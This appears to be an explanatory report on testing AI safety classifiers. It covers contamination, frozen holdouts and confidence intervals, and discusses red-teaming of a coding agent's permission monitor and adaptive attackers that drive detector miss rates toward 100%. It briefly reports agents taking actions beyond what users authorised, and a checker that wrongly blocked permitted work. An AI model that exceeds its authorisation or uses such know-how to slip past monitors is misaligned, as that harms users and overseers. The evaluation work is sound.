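A low score on new data does not prove that a classifier had seen the old data. Neves and colleagues report that the detector protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, and they attribute the difference to contamination. But Fomin found that the same detector caught none of the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, though it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks. It was built to detect prompt injections, so it would score poorly on a set of plainly harmful requests even without contamination. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) more cautiously says that a 57.2% fall in performance on newly written prompts suggests "potential contamination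 effects".

### The HiveTraceGuard-Pro overlap audit

Direct evidence of overlap requires access to the training data. Oblakov and colleagues had this access for their own classifier, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, and searched 736,803 training texts for word sequences from each evaluation text. They first tested the search by inserting evaluation texts into the training data. The search found them all, and it still found versions with 20% cut off.

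The classifier caught all but 4 of the 4,417 attacks in a Russian prompt-injection set, a recall of 0.999. At least 27.1% of those attacks, or about 1,200, overlapped the training data, including 200 substantial verbatim matches. The team had taken training data from the repository that supplied the test set.

The 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate is 0.04% to 0.23%. It is narrow because the set is large, but it applies only to attacks that relate to the training data in the same way as these. Adding more attacks from the same repository would not make it apply more broadly.

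Deleting the known overlaps does not show that the remaining attacks are independent of the training data either. Recall on the roughly 3,220 remaining attacks would be 99.9% even if they included all 4 misses, and Oblakov and colleagues confirm that recall hardly changes. But these attacks come from the same repository as the deleted ones and may share their templates. The team also used some of the repository's attacks as seeds for obfuscated training examples, which disguise text by swapping letters or inserting symbols, and the overlap search cannot match these to their originals. Oblakov and colleagues therefore warn against treating 0.999 as an independent estimate of generalisation.

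The search also misses translations. An English test set contains the same 4,417 attacks, yet the search found an overlap of only 0.07%. The classifier's recall on the English set was 0.88, about 12 points lower than in Russian. Training on the Russian attacks may explain some of this difference, but so may the larger share of Russian in the classifier's training data. Another guard in the comparison, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, also did better in Russian, by 16 points.

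Removing overlap before training is difficult too. An early rule that compared four-character sequences would have deleted 92% to 96% of the candidate training rows, so the team adopted looser rules. As a result, 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public benchmark, still overlapped the training data, even though the team had screened the data against that benchmark. The overlap seems to have had little effect on the Aegis-2.0 score. F1 was 0.823 on all the prompts and 0.809 after the strictest removal of overlapping prompts, which also changed the mix of prompts.

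### Freezing the classifier and scoring it once

Separating the examples solves only half of the problem, because developers can still react to the scores. The following procedure prevents both:

1. **Reserve the holdout before development starts.** Keep related examples together, at whatever level of disjointness the final claim requires.
2. **Restrict access.** Ideally, someone outside the development team stores the set and runs the test.
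3. **Log every query.** Record each time anyone scores a version on the set or reads its examples.
4. **Freeze everything that affects a decision.** This includes the model, the prompt, the threshold and the treatment of any third outcome.
5. **State the analysis in advance.** Name the main measure, the interval method, the subgroups and the grounds for excluding an example.
6. **Score once.** Publish the result even if it is disappointing.
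7. **Demote the set to development use afterwards.** Once the result influences a change, the next version needs a new holdout.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues that AI evaluators should learn from competitions, whose organisers have developed defences against leaks because some entrants try to cheat. The same defences also protect against accidental leaks when a team tests its own classifier.

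A log also lets readers measure past reuse. Oblakov and colleagues did not record how often they queried their three development sets, so nobody can estimate how many classifier versions they compared on them. They acknowledge that their results on these sets may be optimistic, and they kept a fourth set for a single test of the frozen classifier.

Lan and colleagues followed most of this procedure and used each dataset for a different purpose. They tested systems in which a fast classifier allows or blocks clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model for review.

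| Set | Examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt development | 1,000 | Choose one of three prompts for the reviewer |
| Feasibility | 1,000 | Check that the protocol works |
| Classifier calibration | 2,000 | Rescale the classifiers' probabilities and choose the limits for allowing, blocking and sending on |
| Reviewer calibration | 1,000 | Rescale the reviewer's probabilities and set its threshold |
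| Final test | 47,611 | Score the frozen systems on 41,981 attacks and 5,630 benign examples |

The feasibility set is useful because rehearsing on it makes a program less likely to fail during the final run. If a program does fail then, the team has to decide whether a second attempt still counts as scoring the holdout once.

On the final test, the three systems had to send 91.89%, 92.45% and 92.55% of inputs to the reviewer to miss at most 1% of attacks. Finding these rates required the correct labels of the test examples, so Lan and colleagues call them a description of the test results, not a threshold for deployment. They also decline to rank the systems on such small differences.

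The protocol does not ensure that the results generalize. Lan and colleagues state that the calibration and final sets are disjoint but describe no check for near-copies or shared templates. BIPIA supplies 86% of the attacks, so the overall miss rate is mostly a miss rate on BIPIA. Lan and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The reviewer missed 17.1% of attacks at the default threshold of 0.5, which gives a Wilson interval of 16.7% to 17.4% if the examples are independent. They warn that examples may be related because the benchmarks create some by transforming others, which would widen the interval.

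### Dividing 100 attacks

A team with only 100 attacks has to decide how many to use for development. Using more makes it easier to choose the best version but leaves fewer for the holdout, which makes the final miss rate less precise. Suppose the team must choose between two versions that make independent mistakes and have true recalls of 80% and 90%. The table gives the approximate chance of choosing the better one, with ties settled at random, and the Wilson interval for a miss rate of 10% on the holdout.

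| Development attacks | Holdout attacks | Chance of choosing the better version | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 86% | 4.9% to 19.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 92% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 70 | 30 | 95% | 3.5% to 25.6% |

Using 30 attacks for development and 70 for the holdout is reasonable if the published miss rate matters most, though an even split may be better if the team mainly wants to improve the classifier. The intended claim can also set a minimum holdout size. Claiming a miss rate below 5% with 95% one-sided confidence requires at least 59 holdout attacks, even if the classifier misses none, so a holdout of 50 is too small.

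These figures apply to 100 independent attacks. If the attacks are five rewordings of each of 20 templates, the team should divide the templates, for example 6 for development and 14 for the holdout. With a correlation of 0.5 within a template, the 70 holdout attacks would have an effective sample size of only 23.

Nested cross-validation avoids a fixed division. It has an outer loop for scoring and an inner loop for development:

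1. Divide the 100 attacks into five groups of 20, keeping related attacks together, and divide the benign examples in the same way.
2. Set one group aside.
3. Carry out the whole development process on the other 80 attacks. Use cross-validation within those 80 to choose the version and the threshold.
4. Score the chosen version on the 20 attacks set aside.
5. Repeat for the other four groups and combine the results.

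All 100 attacks then contribute to the miss rate, and each is tested on a version developed without it. For an observed miss rate of 10%, the interval would be 5.5% to 17.4%, only slightly narrower than with a holdout of 70. The greater benefit is that each round of development can use 80 attacks instead of 30. The interval is approximate because the five versions share most of their training data.

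Nested cross-validation works only if a program can repeat the entire development process. Developers who have read all 100 attacks carry that knowledge into every round, so the method suits automatic tuning better than handwritten rules or prompts. Its score measures the development process, since each round may choose a different version of the classifier. The version the team deploys is usually built from all 100 attacks and has no score of its own.

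Fresh batches are better for a team that develops by reading mistakes and keeps receiving new attacks, for example from red-teaming. The team freezes the current version, scores it once on the new batch, and then adds the batch to the development set. This also keeps the test up to date as attackers change their methods. However, each batch is small, so the miss rate is uncertain. With 2 misses in 25 attacks, the Wilson interval runs from 2% to 25%. Pooling several batches narrows the interval but averages over several versions of the classifier. Reusing one small holdout through a program such as Thresholdout is impractical because it needs far more than 100 attacks.

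### Official guidance

The most specific official advice on independent test sets comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its 2024 guidance for makers of medical AI software who plan to update it after approval, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The law firm King & Spalding quotes its advice that test data should be "independent of data used for training and tuning". The test data should also generally come from several sites, different from those that supplied the training and tuning data. For a safety classifier, the equivalent of a different site is a different source of attacks, as in Fomin's method. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA explains that "should" means a recommendation.

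An FDA draft from January 2025 goes further on access. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox*, manufacturers should lock test data away from unauthorised users, keep it out of development and leave it uncleaned. Cleaning could inflate a system's score by removing the messy cases it will encounter in use, just as checking only a classifier's apparent mistakes can inflate its score.

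NIST, the US standards agency, has started a voluntary programme that scores models on data their developers never see, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, described in a road map from NIST (2026). The initial tasks involve quantum dots, genomics and video events, not safety classification, according to NIST's *FAQs*. Keeping the data hidden prevents developers from training on it, but NIST publishes the scores, so a developer who submits several versions could still tune to them. NIST also cautions against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, because the programme has few datasets so far.

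In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide meant to make benchmark evaluations of language models more valid and reproducible.

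## What a clean holdout result can show

If a team freezes a classifier and scores it once on a clean, disjoint holdout, the observed miss rate is an unbiased estimate of that classifier's miss rate on attacks drawn in the same way, and its confidence interval is valid. The same holds for the false-alarm rate on the set's benign examples. The team needs separate evidence for each claim about other kinds of attack, real traffic, later versions of the classifier or attackers who adapt.

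### What the estimate refers to

Suppose the holdout's attacks come from a process D, and the frozen classifier would miss a share p of all attacks from D. Because the developers fixed the classifier without using the holdout, it misses each holdout attack with probability p. If the holdout contains n independent attacks, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution with mean np, so the expected value of the observed miss rate is p.

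NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, its accuracy on the holdout's own examples has no sampling error, so a Wilson interval measures uncertainty about generalized accuracy. The interval's meaning depends on which examples count as similar. If evaluators drew the holdout at random from a log of requests, the similar examples are the rest of the log. If they wrote the attacks by hand, the wider population is hypothetical, and readers have to judge which other attacks belong to it.

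The "frozen classifier" includes the software that runs the model as well as the model's weights. Oblakov and colleagues ran the same weights through two test programs. On 3,599 obfuscated benign requests, one program recorded 475 false alarms and the other 500. On 884 safe replies, the false-alarm rates were 2.6% and 4.3%. Both programs omitted the request that each reply answered and presented the reply as a user's message, although the released model's instructions recommend marking it as the assistant's. Switching to the recommended format made little difference on one English benchmark, but the team did not test the change on its Russian sets.

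### HiveTraceGuard-Pro's reserved set

The HiveTraceGuard-Pro report (September 2026) includes a holdout result that differs sharply from the development results. The team scored the frozen classifier once on a set reserved before development and changed nothing afterwards. In the same run, they rescored the three development sets and reproduced all 18 summary figures to ten decimal places, so a change in the test setup does not explain the difference.

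The reserved set contains 156 Russian dialogues, each with an attack and a reply. The attacks are 120 jailbreaks, 22 prompt injections and 14 other harmful requests. The next table compares the results with those on two of the development sets: the team's own Russian robustness set and the English benchmark Aegis-2.0. Ranges are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Errors | Reserved set | Russian robustness set | Aegis-2.0 |
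|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks or harmful requests | 14 of 156, 9.0% (5.4% to 14.5%) | 353 of 3,101, 11.4% (10.3% to 12.5%) | 218 of 1,059, 20.6% (18.3% to 23.1%) |
| Missed harmful replies | 19 of 85, 22.4% (14.8% to 32.3%) | 11 of 61, 18.0% (10.4% to 29.5%) | 76 of 394, 19.3% (15.7% to 23.5%) |
| False alarms on safe replies | 40 of 71, 56.3% (44.8% to 67.3%) | 38 of 884, 4.3% (3.1% to 5.8%) | 81 of 419, 19.3% (15.8% to 23.4%) |

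Seventy-one replies are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely, but enough to refute the claim that the development figures apply to safe replies in general. If the true rate on these replies were 19.3%, the classifier would flag about 14 of the 71, and the chance of it flagging 40 or more would be less than one in a billion. Even with 20 replies, the chance of 11 or more false alarms would be 0.04%.

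Refuting a claim of a low error rate takes far fewer examples than supporting one. Supporting a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, at 95% confidence, takes at least 59 safe replies with none flagged. But if the classifier flags three of the first five safe replies, that is already strong evidence against the claim, because it would happen in only about one in 900 tests if the true rate were 5%.

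The replies may also be related, since several could continue the same kind of role-play. That would widen the interval, but even if the 71 replies carried only as much information as seven independent ones, the lower limit would still be about 24%, just above the upper limit for Aegis-2.0.

The miss rate on requests shows no such jump, for several possible reasons. Most harmful requests in the robustness set are obfuscated, which makes them harder to detect. On that set's 345 unobfuscated harmful requests, the classifier missed only 14, or 4.1%. If the reserved attacks are mostly unobfuscated too, 4.1% is the fairer comparison, and the miss rate may have roughly doubled. If the classifier readily flags role-play, that would also help it catch jailbreaks while causing false alarms on harmless role-play. The reserved set contains no benign requests, so it can't be used to measure false alarms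 on requests.

Training overlap could also have lowered the miss rate. The team removed training rows that overlapped with the reserved set but left the set out of its later audit, so some overlap may remain even though the set did not influence development decisions. Overlap is unlikely to explain the false alarms, because training on an example normally makes a classifier better at judging it.

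### Why the gap is not an estimate of selection bias

Oblakov and colleagues call the reserved set an "out-of-development check" and do not attribute the gap to selection bias, because the set contains different kinds of examples from the development sets. Its safe replies continue a jailbreak's role-play but contain nothing harmful. The classifier flagged 22 of the 40 safe replies that refused the request and 18 of the 31 that complied.

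The size of the gap also suggests a shift. Choosing the best of 50 equally good, independent versions on 884 safe replies would lower the reported false-alarm rate by only about 1.5 percentage points, far less than the 52-point gap. Correcting individual errors could add more bias than this selection does. But the two development sets differ by 15 points even though the team used both to make decisions, so the kind of reply clearly matters a great deal.

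*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found a similar weakness in detectors that read a language model's internal activations. Across six models, the standard detector flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", harmless counterparts of conversations that contain an attack. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced this to 17% in applications the training data covered. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data already pairs many harmful examples with benign ones, but only 600 of its 464,092 rows come from a block of role-play continuations, so adding more of these might help.

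### A design that separates bias from shift

Recht and colleagues split the difference between an old and a new test score into three parts. For error rates, with D as the source of the old set and D′ as the source of the new one, the split is:

new rate − old rate = (true rate on D − old rate) + (true rate on D′ − true rate on D) + (new rate − true rate on D′)

The bracket with the old rate contains the optimistic bias from reuse and the sampling error of the original set. The bracket with both true rates is the distribution shift, and the last bracket is the sampling error of the new set. The reserved set gives a new rate but no estimate of the true rate on D, so we can't use it to separate bias from shift.

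A fresh random draw from the development source would supply the missing estimate. Recht and colleagues note that the creators of a benchmark could have collected a larger set, split it at random and kept one part hidden for years, but they knew of no such arrangement for either of the benchmarks they studied. A safety team could do this on a smaller scale:

1. Before development, divide the source's examples at random into two halves. Keep each prompt with its obfuscated versions and its harmless twin.
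2. Develop on one half and lock the other away.
3. Collect a holdout from a new source and lock it away too.
4. Freeze the classifier and score all three sets in one run.

Suppose the false-alarm rate is 4.3% on the development half, 6.3% on the locked half and 56.3% on the new source. The estimated bias is then 2 percentage points and the estimated shift is 50 percentage points.

Measuring the bias takes more examples than measuring the shift, because the bias is usually much smaller. With 884 safe replies in each half and a rate near 4%, the 95% margin for the difference is about 2 points, so a bias of 2 points would barely be detectable. With 71 replies in the locked half, the margin would be about 5 points.

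A team that did not reserve half of its examples at the start can still write new ones by the original method, as GuardNet's team could. The new set is weaker evidence than a reserved half, because the writers may have changed their habits or learned what the classifier gets wrong, and any resulting difference in scores would look like bias. The team can also score earlier versions of the classifier on the new set to see whether later gains carry over, as Recht and colleagues did with image models, but this can't reveal a bias that all versions share equally.

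### Other kinds of attack

The miss rate can rise or fall when the kind of attack changes. The table gives results from *Confidently Wrong* for the larger version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 detector, at the paper's fixed threshold. Ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals.

| Test examples | Attacks | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections | 263 | 53.2% (46.8% to 59.3%) | 1.0%, by construction |
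| Jailbreaks | 396 | 1.0% (0.3% to 2.0%) | 16.6% |
| Scams or misinformation planted in documents | 60 | 21.7% (11.7% to 33.3%) | 14.5% |
| Planted instructions that change the model's task | 150 | 69.3% (62.0% to 76.7%) | 14.5% |
| Harmless prompts with words typical of attacks | 0 | undefined | 19.2% |

The interval for direct injections contains none of the other three miss rates. It correctly describes sampling error for direct injections only. Across all three detectors, miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. A threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts flagged 14% to 19% of benign examples elsewhere, so the false-alarm rate did not generalize either.

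Evaluators who want to cover several kinds of attack need a separate holdout for each. A pooled miss rate would mostly reflect the proportion of each kind, since jailbreaks make up 46% of the 869 attacks in the table.

### Real traffic

Examples taken from real traffic may not give the error rate for that traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six test sets from production, made up of harmful cases that the guardrail had let through, benign traffic that it had wrongly flagged, and some benign cases that people wrote to fill gaps. These sets are good for checking whether an update corrects known mistakes, but the version that made those mistakes would get nearly all of the collected traffic wrong, whatever its error rate in use.

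A test set made up of an old version's errors leaves out any new mistakes an update introduces. Suppose the old version was wrong on 1% of all traffic. The update corrects 90% of those errors but makes new ones on 0.5% of the traffic the old version judged correctly. On the set of past errors, the error rate falls from 100% to 10%. On all traffic, it falls from 1% to about 0.6%, a reduction of only 40%.

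To make a claim about real traffic, evaluators need a random sample of it or a sample with known selection probabilities. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of a million requests and passes the rest. Reviewers check a random fifth of the flagged requests and find 200 attacks, then check a random 1% of the passed requests and find 2. Weighting each attack by the inverse of its chance of selection gives an estimated 1,000 attacks caught and 200 missed, for an estimated miss rate of 16.7%.

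This estimate is unbiased for the number of missed attacks, but it depends on only two observed misses. A 95% Poisson interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 42%. The sample is representative, but the estimate is very imprecise even though reviewers read almost 11,000 requests.

### Apollo Research's retest of auto mode

A holdout result describes one trained copy of a classifier. Retraining, even with the same data and settings, gives a somewhat different classifier. Oblakov and colleagues trained two more copies of HiveTraceGuard-Pro, and F1 on obfuscated requests averaged 84.4% across the three copies, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. They released the first copy before training the others, so they did not pick its score of 85.2% as the best of three.

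Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, helped measure a deliberate change to Claude Code's auto mode. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company inserted failures into records of real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, the pilot lasted two weeks and used three datasets, covering broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo shared recommendations and some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public.

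Apollo retested the changed classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic concludes that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Anthropic was shown. This is a reasonable use of a holdout, because developers can't write fixes for attacks they have never seen. Anthropic doesn't say whether Apollo knew the held-out results when it wrote its recommendations. If it did, the recommendations could have given the developers some information about the held-out attacks.

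The only overall rates that Anthropic gives pool the shared and held-out sets. The miss rate on both together fell from 12% to 7%. The shared attacks had guided the changes, so they were development data, and pooling hides how much of the fall occurred on the clean set. If the held-out miss rate was m before the changes, the two transition rates put it afterwards at:

0.5m + 0.02(1 − m)

The next table shows three invented cases with equally large sets. All of them fit the published figures.

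| Held-out miss rate | Shared miss rate | Pooled miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 11.6% | 4% to 2.4% | 12% to 7% |
| 12% to 7.8% | 12% to 6.2% | 12% to 7% |
| 4% to 3.9% | 20% to 10.1% | 12% to 7% |

In the last case, the classifier hardly improved on the clean set because it newly missed almost as many attacks as it newly caught. Separate before-and-after rates would show which case applies.

The number of attacks matters too, because rerunning an unaltered classifier would also change some verdicts, with about as many new misses as new catches. If the held-out miss rate was 12%, 100 attacks would give about 6 new catches and 2 new misses, with an exact McNemar p-value of 0.29. With 300 attacks, there would be about 18 new catches and 5 new misses, and the p-value would be 0.01. The post doesn't give these counts.

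The holdout result also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the changed classifier. A classifier that had only become stricter would also catch more attacks, although a uniformly stricter one would not start missing attacks it had caught before. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not a miss rate for real traffic, since the attacks are synthetic and more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The result also becomes outdated as auto mode changes. Apollo Research expects new versions of such monitors to trigger new test campaigns.

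### An independent stress test with 115 misses in 142

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), an outside study, reported a much higher miss rate for auto mode than Anthropic's 17%. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old branches or cancelling stale computing jobs. According to the benchmark's reference answers, 142 of the 253 actions that would change something exceeded what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%, from a bootstrap that keeps actions from the same request together). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions.

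The 81% and 17% miss rates can both be correct because they describe different populations. The gap is too large for sampling error to explain. Anthropic's examples came from its employees' ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. They describe the difference as sensitivity to the workload, "not a flaw in Anthropic's measurement". If one in ten excessive actions in real use resembled Ji and colleagues' examples and the rest resembled Anthropic's, the overall miss rate would be 0.1 × 81% + 0.9 × 17% = 23.4%.

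The two tests also differed in what they counted as part of the system. Of the 115 misses, 51 were actions that auto mode exempts from classification by design, so the classifier never judged them. Counting them is right for a user who wants to know what auto mode as a whole prevents. For the classifier alone, the miss rate was 64 of 91, or 70.3%, still about four times Anthropic's figure.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the reference answers. In a quarter of the requests, the user asks about "the stale jobs" or similar items without saying "my", yet the reference answer permits changes only to the user's own items. Yang and colleagues reran the benchmark in November 2026 with three coding agents and recorded a new set of 143 actions that went beyond what the reference answers permit. For 132 of these, the deciding rule appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output.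 When they added the rules to the requests, Claude Code's checker missed far fewer of these actions, and the share of permitted actions it wrongly blocked fell from 42% to 2%.

It is debatable whether allowing an action that breaks an unstated rule should count as a miss. The file is still deleted or the job cancelled, and a careful assistant might have asked before acting. But a classifier can't apply a rule it wasn't given, so the 81% reflects both missing information and poor judgement. Yang and colleagues recommend that reports state how evaluators decided the labels and what information the classifier had.

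The stress test's overall miss rate is less stable than its interval suggests, for two reasons. First, one of the four kinds of task, deleting stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. The miss rate on job cancellation was 53%. Second, a language model labelled each action by comparing it with the reference answers, and a person who checked 50 of the labels disagreed with 6. Reversing those six changes the miss rate by less than 1.5 points, but a similar rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels.

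In the November rerun, Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 actions, or 54%, which does not establish that it had improved. The comparable earlier miss rate, for actions the classifier actually judged, was 70.3%, which falls within the confidence interval for 13 of 24. The actions also differed, because a newer agent had proposed them. That agent made 24 excessive proposals, compared with 91 earlier, which probably matters more to users than the change in the miss rate. To compare the classifiers themselves, evaluators would have to give both versions the same recorded actions.

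### Attackers who adapt

A fixed holdout measures the average miss rate over attacks that someone chose in advance. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt independently gets past the classifier with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a classifier misses 1% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and a 95% chance after 300. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who repeats one bad idea may never succeed, while one who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts than this calculation suggests.

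In *Confidently Wrong*, an automated adaptive attacker pushed the detectors' miss rates close to 100% without access to their internal workings. Several of the evaluations above exclude this threat. Oblakov and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, although they published the model's weights, which lets attackers practise on their own computers. Yang and colleagues studied only excessive actions that arose from harmless requests. The 720 failed attempts against auto mode used attacks that Anthropic says were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results. They are evidence about attacks carried over from an older model, but not about attacks developed by practising on the current ones.

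Fixed sets remain useful for comparing versions of a classifier. If a new version misses attacks that the old one caught, it is weaker against anyone who reuses those attacks, and a paired test can detect this with fairly few examples. Fixed sets also take little effort to rerun after every update. Every version gets the same test, whereas a red team's members learn as they go and may try harder against one version than another.

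This defence is sound as long as the models are compared on the kinds of attack in the set. On ImageNet, the ranking of models barely changed on new images, but nobody chose those images to defeat a particular model. Rankings of safety classifiers can reverse from one kind of attack to another, even without an adaptive attacker. In *Confidently Wrong*, the detector ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.88 on direct injections, compared with 0.78 for the smaller version of Prompt-Guard-2. On scams and misinformation planted in documents, ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.44, compared with 0.69 for the same Prompt-Guard-2 model.

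A fixed set is more informative about adaptive attackers when the classifier does badly on it. A high miss rate is a warning because an attacker who can use the attacks in the set can succeed at least that often. A low miss rate puts no upper limit on how often new attacks would succeed. To test new attacks, evaluators need people or programs that search for them by responding to the frozen classifier's decisions, and they need to report how much effort the search took. They can then add any attacks it finds to the fixed set as regression tests for the next version.
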